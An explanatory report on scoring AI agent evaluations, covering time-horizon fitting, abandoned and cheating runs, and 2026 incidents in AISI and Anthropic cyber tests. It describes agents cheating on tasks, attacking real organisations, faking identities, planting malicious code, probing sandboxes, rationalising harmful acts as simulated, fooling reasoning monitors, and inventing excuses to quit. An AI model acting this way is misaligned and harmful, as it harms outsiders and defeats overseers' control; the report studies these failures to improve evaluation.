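Take an agent with h = 100 minutes and b = 0.6. Its 80% time horizon is about 20 minutes. Now suppose that it abandons 20% of its runs at random, however long the task. Its success rate becomes 0.8 × P(t), which reaches 50% where P(t) is 62.5%. Solving for t gives

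$$t = 100 \times 2^{-\ln(0.625/0.375)/0.6} \approx 55 \text{ minutes}$$

A habit that causes an agent to fail a fifth of its runs therefore cuts the agent's 50% horizon almost in half. It also leaves the agent with no 80% horizon, because the success rate stays just below 80% even on the shortest tasks.

Agents may instead be more likely to quit as tasks get longer. Suppose the chance of quitting reaches 20% at 100 minutes, and the agent keeps working on a task of t minutes with probability 0.8^(t/100). The success rate is then 50% at about 68 minutes and 80% at about 16 minutes. The 80% horizon hardly changes, since the agent rarely quits tasks that short. An evaluator who knows only the overall share of abandoned runs can't work out how much those runs shortened the horizon.

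### How METR fits the curve

METR uses the same kind of curve, with natural logarithms, and treats every run as either a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, Kwa and colleagues count a run as a success if it reaches a threshold. On most of these tasks, the threshold is the target score that METR also set for people. On seven research engineering tasks, it is the average score of people who worked for about eight hours. An agent that quits just below the threshold therefore fails, as does one that never started.

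When Kwa and colleagues counted partial credit, the 50% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about one hour to nearly two. They think this overstates what recent models can do, because averaging half marks is easier than matching a person half the time.

In its March 2026 analysis of the method, METR (2026) sets out the fit in full. For each model, software looks for the values of h and b that maximise

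$$\sum_t w_t \left[ S_t \log p_t + (1 - S_t) \log(1 - p_t) \right]$$

Here S_t is the model's observed success rate on task t and p_t is the rate the curve predicts. The weight w_t is 1/√n for a task from a family of n similar tasks, so a family of 16 has four times the influence of a single task rather than 16 times. METR estimates the uncertainty by repeating the fit on random resamples of the families, tasks and runs.

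The logarithms make the fit very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. When an agent fails a task, the penalty is about 6.9 if the curve predicted a 99.9% chance of success, but 3.0 if it predicted 95%. Fitting minimizes the total penalty, so failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, which also changes its predictions for long tasks.

METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. A strong agent that occasionally quits an easy task can therefore receive a longer 50% horizon than one that never does. METR doesn't report how many of the short-task failures were early stops.

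The fitted curve also cannot level off below 100%. Suppose the earlier agent, which abandons 20% of its runs at random, attempts 11 tasks, each twice as long as the last, from 1 minute to about 17 hours. Applying METR's method to its average results, with each task weighted equally, gives a 50% horizon of about 35 minutes, although its success rate actually crosses 50% at 55 minutes. The curve is too high for the shortest and longest tasks and too low in between. It also gives an 80% horizon of about two and a half minutes, although the agent's success rate is below 80% at every length.

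A reader can't use the 80% horizon as a separate check for this. METR (2026) acknowledges that the 20% and 80% horizons aren't fully independent of the 50% horizon, because all three are calculated from the curve's only two adjustable numbers, h and b.

METR tried an alternative that comes close to solving the problem. It multiplies every prediction by 0.995, a ceiling that leaves the agent some chance of failing even on a trivial task. METR based the number loosely on research on human reliability and didn't choose it carefully. For an agent that often quits, an evaluator could instead estimate the ceiling from the transcripts, which would give 0.8 in the example. The evaluator could then report h as the horizon for runs in which the agent keeps working, and the ceiling as a separate measure of persistence. This works only if the agent quits about equally often at every task length.

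Across the alternatives METR tried, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. METR thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve.

Failures concentrated at one task length can also distort the fit. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes. It failed every task lasting two to four hours, and those failures pulled the curve down. An agent that tends to abandon one kind of task could produce the same pattern if the suite has only a few tasks of some length and they happen to be of that kind.

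### How METR treats people who gave up

METR's time horizons also depend on how long people take to complete the tasks. METR counts an agent's abandoned run as a failure, which lowers the agent's success rate, but it excludes people's abandoned attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times only. For METR's main collection of longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful human attempts out of about 460.

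They give two reasons. Measuring how people's success rate on every task changes with time would take far more attempts than they could collect. They also wanted to exclude failures for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. Recordings showed that people sometimes gave up on tasks that seemed within their ability.

Dropping unsuccessful human attempts tends to make tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who finish are often the fast ones. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in 2 and 4.5 hours, and two give up. METR would rate the task at 3 hours, the geometric mean of 2 and 4.5. If the others would have needed 8 and 12.5 hours, the geometric mean for all four would be about 5.5 hours. An agent that solves this task half the time gets credit for a 3-hour task when it arguably deserves credit for a 5.5-hour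 one.

The bias is greatest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the people succeeded. Kwa and colleagues conclude that they may be underestimating both how capable the models are and how fast the models are improving.

Another error probably has the opposite effect. METR found that individual human times are noisy, with about 80% falling within a factor of three of the task's true length. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks that appear longest, which makes the strongest models look better than they are. When METR capped every task at 8 hours, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%. Nobody has measured the two errors together, so it isn't clear which is larger.

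Few of the longest tasks have human times to filter. In the January 2026 update of the task suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more have measured human times, and the rest have estimates (METR, 2026). METR based such estimates partly on similar tasks that people had completed, so leaving out those who gave up may still affect the estimates indirectly.

The human time horizon of about 1.5 hours counts every abandoned attempt as a failure, as METR does for agents. Some of the people may have been unable to do the tasks, so early quitting may not be the only reason the figure is so low. Still, when a reader compares an agent's horizon with a person's working day, stopping early counts against the agent but not the person.

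### "Every completed run"

In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its Zero Energy network "in every completed run". That result excludes runs that didn't finish, so its meaning depends on how many runs were unfinished and why they ended.

The counting rule makes no difference for GPT-6.2 Astra. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved the network in all 11 runs that finished. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) both attribute the missing twelfth run to an unrelated infrastructure problem. Leaving that run out is reasonable because the problem had nothing to do with the model's ability. Counting it as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's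 success rate from 100% to 92%.

The small number of runs creates more uncertainty than the missing run does. An agent with a true success rate of 78% would solve 12 out of 12 about one time in 20.

In other tests, leaving out crashed runs could cause a larger error, because long runs have more time to crash and failed runs are often longer than successful ones. Suppose that, without crashes, an agent would succeed in half of its runs after 10 hours and fail in the other half after 40. If the chance of a crash is 1% in each hour, about 90% of the runs that would succeed are completed, but only 67% of those that would fail. The success rate among completed runs is then 57% instead of 50%. This rate would be far more misleading if an evaluator also treated runs that the agent had refused or abandoned as incomplete and excluded them.

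AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so its result shows what they can do without them. According to Thesis9, OpenAI has said that AISI tested a pre-launch version and that the released model has tighter safeguards. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it did not give them login details. The 100% success rate therefore applies to an attacker who already has a foothold in the network.

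GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0%, but AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

The headlines used another counting rule, the best run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin reports that its median success took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. An attacker who can launch many runs at once may care most about the fastest, but the median is a better guide to the time and cost of a single run.

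### When the agent cheats

Evaluators face the same choices when an agent reaches the required result by breaking the rules. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, and counts it as failure by default. Like a refused run, a run that involves cheating doesn't show whether the agent could have done the task properly.

Suppose an agent attempts a long task six times. It solves the task honestly twice, fails once and cheats three times. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator excludes the attempts with cheating and 83% if cheating counts as success.

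The same three rules produced METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, shown here with their uncertainty:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | more than 270 hours | not reported |

The upper end of the interval in the middle row, 11,400 hours, is almost six years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable, so the two larger figures come almost entirely from extending the curve beyond the data.

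Counting cheating as success gives a high estimate, and counting it as failure gives a low one, because it assumes that the model could not have solved any of those tasks honestly. Neither estimate is a strict limit, since the Opus 4.6 experiment showed that better results on easy tasks can lower a fitted horizon. The results also depend on METR catching the cheating, because any that it missed counted as success under all three rules.

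The counting rule changed Sol's horizon far more than other choices have changed the horizons of earlier models.

| Model | Change | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | The same tasks in Inspect instead of METR's older test software | 94 → 78 minutes |
| GPT-5 | New task suite and test software | 138 → 214 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Partial credit instead of pass or fail | about 1 hour → nearly 2 hours |
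| Claude Opus 4.6 | Only tasks that METR has kept private | 12 → 7.2 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating left out instead of failed | 11.3 → 71 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating counted as success | 11.3 → more than 270 hours |

If the 11.3-hour figure were right, Sol would be about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. That would be surprising only if Sol could do much more without cheating than its honest results show. An evaluator could try to find out whether it can by repeating the runs in which Sol cheated, but with clearer rules, as with refusals, because METR thinks the instructions and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

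METR based its conclusion about risk on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, rather than on any of the three figures. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the published report, though METR states that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

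## When stopping or asking was the right act

Correcting a score for an early stop makes sense only if the agent should have continued. An agent should stop when a task has no solution within its permitted limits, and it should ask before taking a step that may harm someone.

Ordinary scoring gives it little reason to do either. Suppose that an agent is stuck, and that if it continues it has a probability p of succeeding and a probability h of doing harm. If success earns one point, harm costs L points and stopping earns nothing, continuing is the better choice only when

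$$p > hL$$

Few tests deduct points for harm, so continuing usually can't score worse than stopping. If a test gave 1 point for success, deducted 10 for harm and gave 0 for stopping, an agent with a 30% chance of success and a 5% chance of doing harm should stop, because continuing would score −0.2 on average.

### AISI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's cyber tests attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the providers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

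Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The 9 runs may therefore overstate how often Mythos 5 would start behaving this way on its own.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI noticed unusual network traffic, shut down all the runs within about an hour and found no evidence of real-world harm.

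AISI lists the agent's persistence as one cause. The agent kept looking for ways to achieve a difficult objective, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone or forbidden it from doing so.

A faulty prompt made matters worse in a number of runs by leading the agent to conclude, wrongly, that the task had no solution within its scope. An agent that concludes this should say so and stop. AISI thinks there is good reason to believe that near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules. However, the agent also broke the rules in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI's announcement doesn't give separate rates for runs with and without the fault, so it's unclear how much the fault mattered.

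Outside experts disagreed about where the fault lay. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute emphasises human decisions, saying that people asked a system to hack and it hacked. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, points out that agents from several developers have chosen unauthorised routes, although the companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent this. The runs with correct instructions support Hobbhahn's concern, since a badly specified task can't explain them. But they don't refute Mitchell, because AISI had also chosen to leave the internet open.

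### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four other cases in which Claude models entered real systems during capture-the-flag tests. The prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag and said the agents had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

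| Model | State of the task | What the agent did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The agent had accidentally cut off its own target | Broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's data | It ran out of tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The agent had failed to get the flag from the intended target | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
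| Internal research model | The test environment had shut down the target after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | The agent recognised that the company was real and stopped the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The agent may have been following the intended solution | Published a malicious package in a public software repository, then used a security company's leaked credentials | The session timed out |

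In the first and third incidents, the task became impossible during the run, so stopping was the right act. The Opus 4.6 agent recognised that it could no longer reach its target and tried to abort, but the command failed because the harness was misconfigured. The agent tried to give up seven more times. If the first attempt had worked, the run would have ended before the agent attacked anyone.

Anthropic tested whether permission to stop would have helped the internal research model. The researchers replayed parts of its run with new instructions that allowed the agent to end the task without penalty if a failure in the environment had made the task impossible. In replays that began when the agent discovered that its target was gone, it always abandoned the task within four turns. In replays that began later, after it had debated whether its surroundings were real, it abandoned the task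 within ten turns only 40% of the time. The new instructions also hinted that the environment might fail, so the permission may not account for the whole effect.

Anthropic identifies two faults in the models, recklessness and biased reasoning. It defines recklessness as a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is doing.

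Mythos 5 is the clearest case of a model discounting evidence. When Anthropic showed each tool output on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, adding signs of realism raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Adding a line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it searched for a simulated way to publish instead.

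Opus 4.7 made a different mistake by assuming that anything it could reach from the test network was part of the exercise. When researchers paused the run and asked, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, but in 75% it also said that it had authorisation. In unmodified replays, it accessed the company's site about 69% of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

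The operator's note amounts to the answer the agent would have received if it had asked. Asking would probably have ended the attack if anyone had been there to reply. But the model questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays, so adding a person to answer questions might not have been enough.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because the replays began partway through runs that were already going wrong, and other models graded most of the results. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate.

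In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had decided that Claude's statements about its beliefs didn't justify such strong claims about what it believed. The same caution applies to an agent's stated reason for giving up.

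### Did instructions to persist contribute?

Evaluators often tell agents to keep working, and AISI told its agents to be tenacious in its 2025 study of transcripts. There is little evidence that such instructions contributed to the incidents of 2026. Neither AISI's announcement nor Anthropic's September assessment mentions an instruction to persist or describes an experiment that added or removed one.

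Nudges probably didn't cause the incidents in Anthropic's tests. A nudge normally reaches the agent as a user message, and Anthropic describes these transcripts as alternating between reasoning and tool calls, with no human messages. AISI's July runs may have included Inspect's default nudges, but Inspect sends those only when an agent stops calling tools.

There is better evidence that having no way to stop contributed. The Opus 4.6 agent carried on after its harness failed to let it stop, and the internal research model usually quit when it had permission. In both cases, the harness kept the agent working on a task it could not complete, whether or not anyone had told it to persist.

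Training may also have made Mythos 5 less willing to stop. Anthropic had a few early training tasks in which a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure and did not try to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and a second without them, and also penalized the second version for asking unnecessary clarifying questions.

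Anthropic released the version without the impossible tasks. Employees found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. The company now thinks removing the tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, and no longer thinks they were particularly responsible for laziness.

A later experiment supports this view. Anthropic went back to a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training, which averaged about 5.2 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Further training with a wider range of tasks about appropriate limits brought the average down to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. However, the experiment didn't measure willingness to stop, isolate the effect of the impossible tasks, or show whether the penalty for questions did any harm.

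In another Anthropic experiment, researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. If the latest message has that much influence, a message to continue could keep an agent going just when it is about to stop for a good reason.

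Anthropic didn't test whether persistence instructions and nudges make agents more likely to take harmful actions. An evaluator could give agents a task with no permitted solution and compare the number of harmful actions with and without the instructions and nudges. Until someone does, it is reasonable to suspect that such instructions can contribute to harm, but there isn't enough evidence to blame them for these incidents.

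### What evaluators changed by October 2026

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume because it had made the three changes it had promised: tightening control of internet access, introducing monitoring during runs and reassessing how it designs tests. In August, AISI had said it was adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and that agents can solve them by the intended route.

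Anthropic also paused some of its testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, sets out practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- Run cyber tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape the sandbox first, under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
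- Confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle.
- State in every prompt which targets and actions are in scope. Write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims ("You do not have internet access").
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if the agent goes out of scope.

The advice on wording addresses a problem in the earlier tests. Falsely telling an agent that there is no internet gives it a reason to treat real systems as simulated, but an instruction still applies if the configuration is wrong.

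Checking beforehand that a task is solvable prevents only some impossible tasks. It would have caught a fault like the one in AISI's prompt, but not the two targets in Anthropic's incidents that became unreachable during the run. For those, the harness needs to check that the target is still available and accept an agent's decision to stop. Solvability is also hard to check for tasks without a known solution, such as most of those in ExploitGym.

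Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in that summer's incidents. But a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can wrongly accept the agent's justification for its actions. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because it accepted the agent's reasoning that everything was simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was hidden. In METR's work on deliberate underperformance, however, monitors did better with the reasoning, so evaluators may need to run a monitor both with and without it. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught these behaviours.

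### Tests where the right answer is to stop

If evaluators remove impossible tasks from their capability tests, they need separate tests to show whether an agent stops when it should. *Agentic Self-Awareness*, for example, pairs impossible tasks with feasible ones. After the incidents, Anthropic added pre-release tests of what a model does when it can't complete a task within the rules.

In one of these tests, the agent faces a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. Another AI model runs the scenario and simulates the internet. Anthropic counts a run as severely harmful if the agent does any of several things, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system. A second test gives the agent software and data tasks that it can't complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox.

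| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A model that shows restraint in one test may not show it in the other. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of its runs on the first test. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, although Sonnet 4.6 did so more often according to Anthropic's own figures.

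Anthropic warns that these rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the model running the scenario tries to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic is also unsure how far the results apply to the real world. In every severely harmful run, the agent's reasoning correctly treated the systems or the people as fake.

AISI takes a firmer view. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators treat attacks in simulations as important evidence even when the agent's reasoning mentions a simulation. They recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The incidents support the recommendation, because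 Mythos 5 also justified its actions on the real internet by saying it was in a simulation. According to AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

Anthropic's two tests still don't measure how often an agent stops correctly. An agent that does no harm may use its whole budget on useless attempts or falsely claim success. An agent that quits every task immediately would score 0%, the best possible score, in both columns.

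Biased reasoning can also lead an agent to quit too easily. Anthropic used a classifier to look for such reasoning in Mythos 5's training. In about 19% of the episodes the classifier flagged, the model had invented an excuse to give up. In one example, it called a task infeasible, reconsidered, and then declared it impossible anyway.

A test of restraint therefore needs solvable tasks too, and their proportion affects how often an agent's "impossible" verdicts are right. Suppose an agent correctly reports 90% of impossible tasks as impossible but also wrongly reports 10% of solvable ones as impossible. If half the tasks in the test are impossible, 90% of its "impossible" verdicts are right, but if only one task in ten is impossible, 50% are right.
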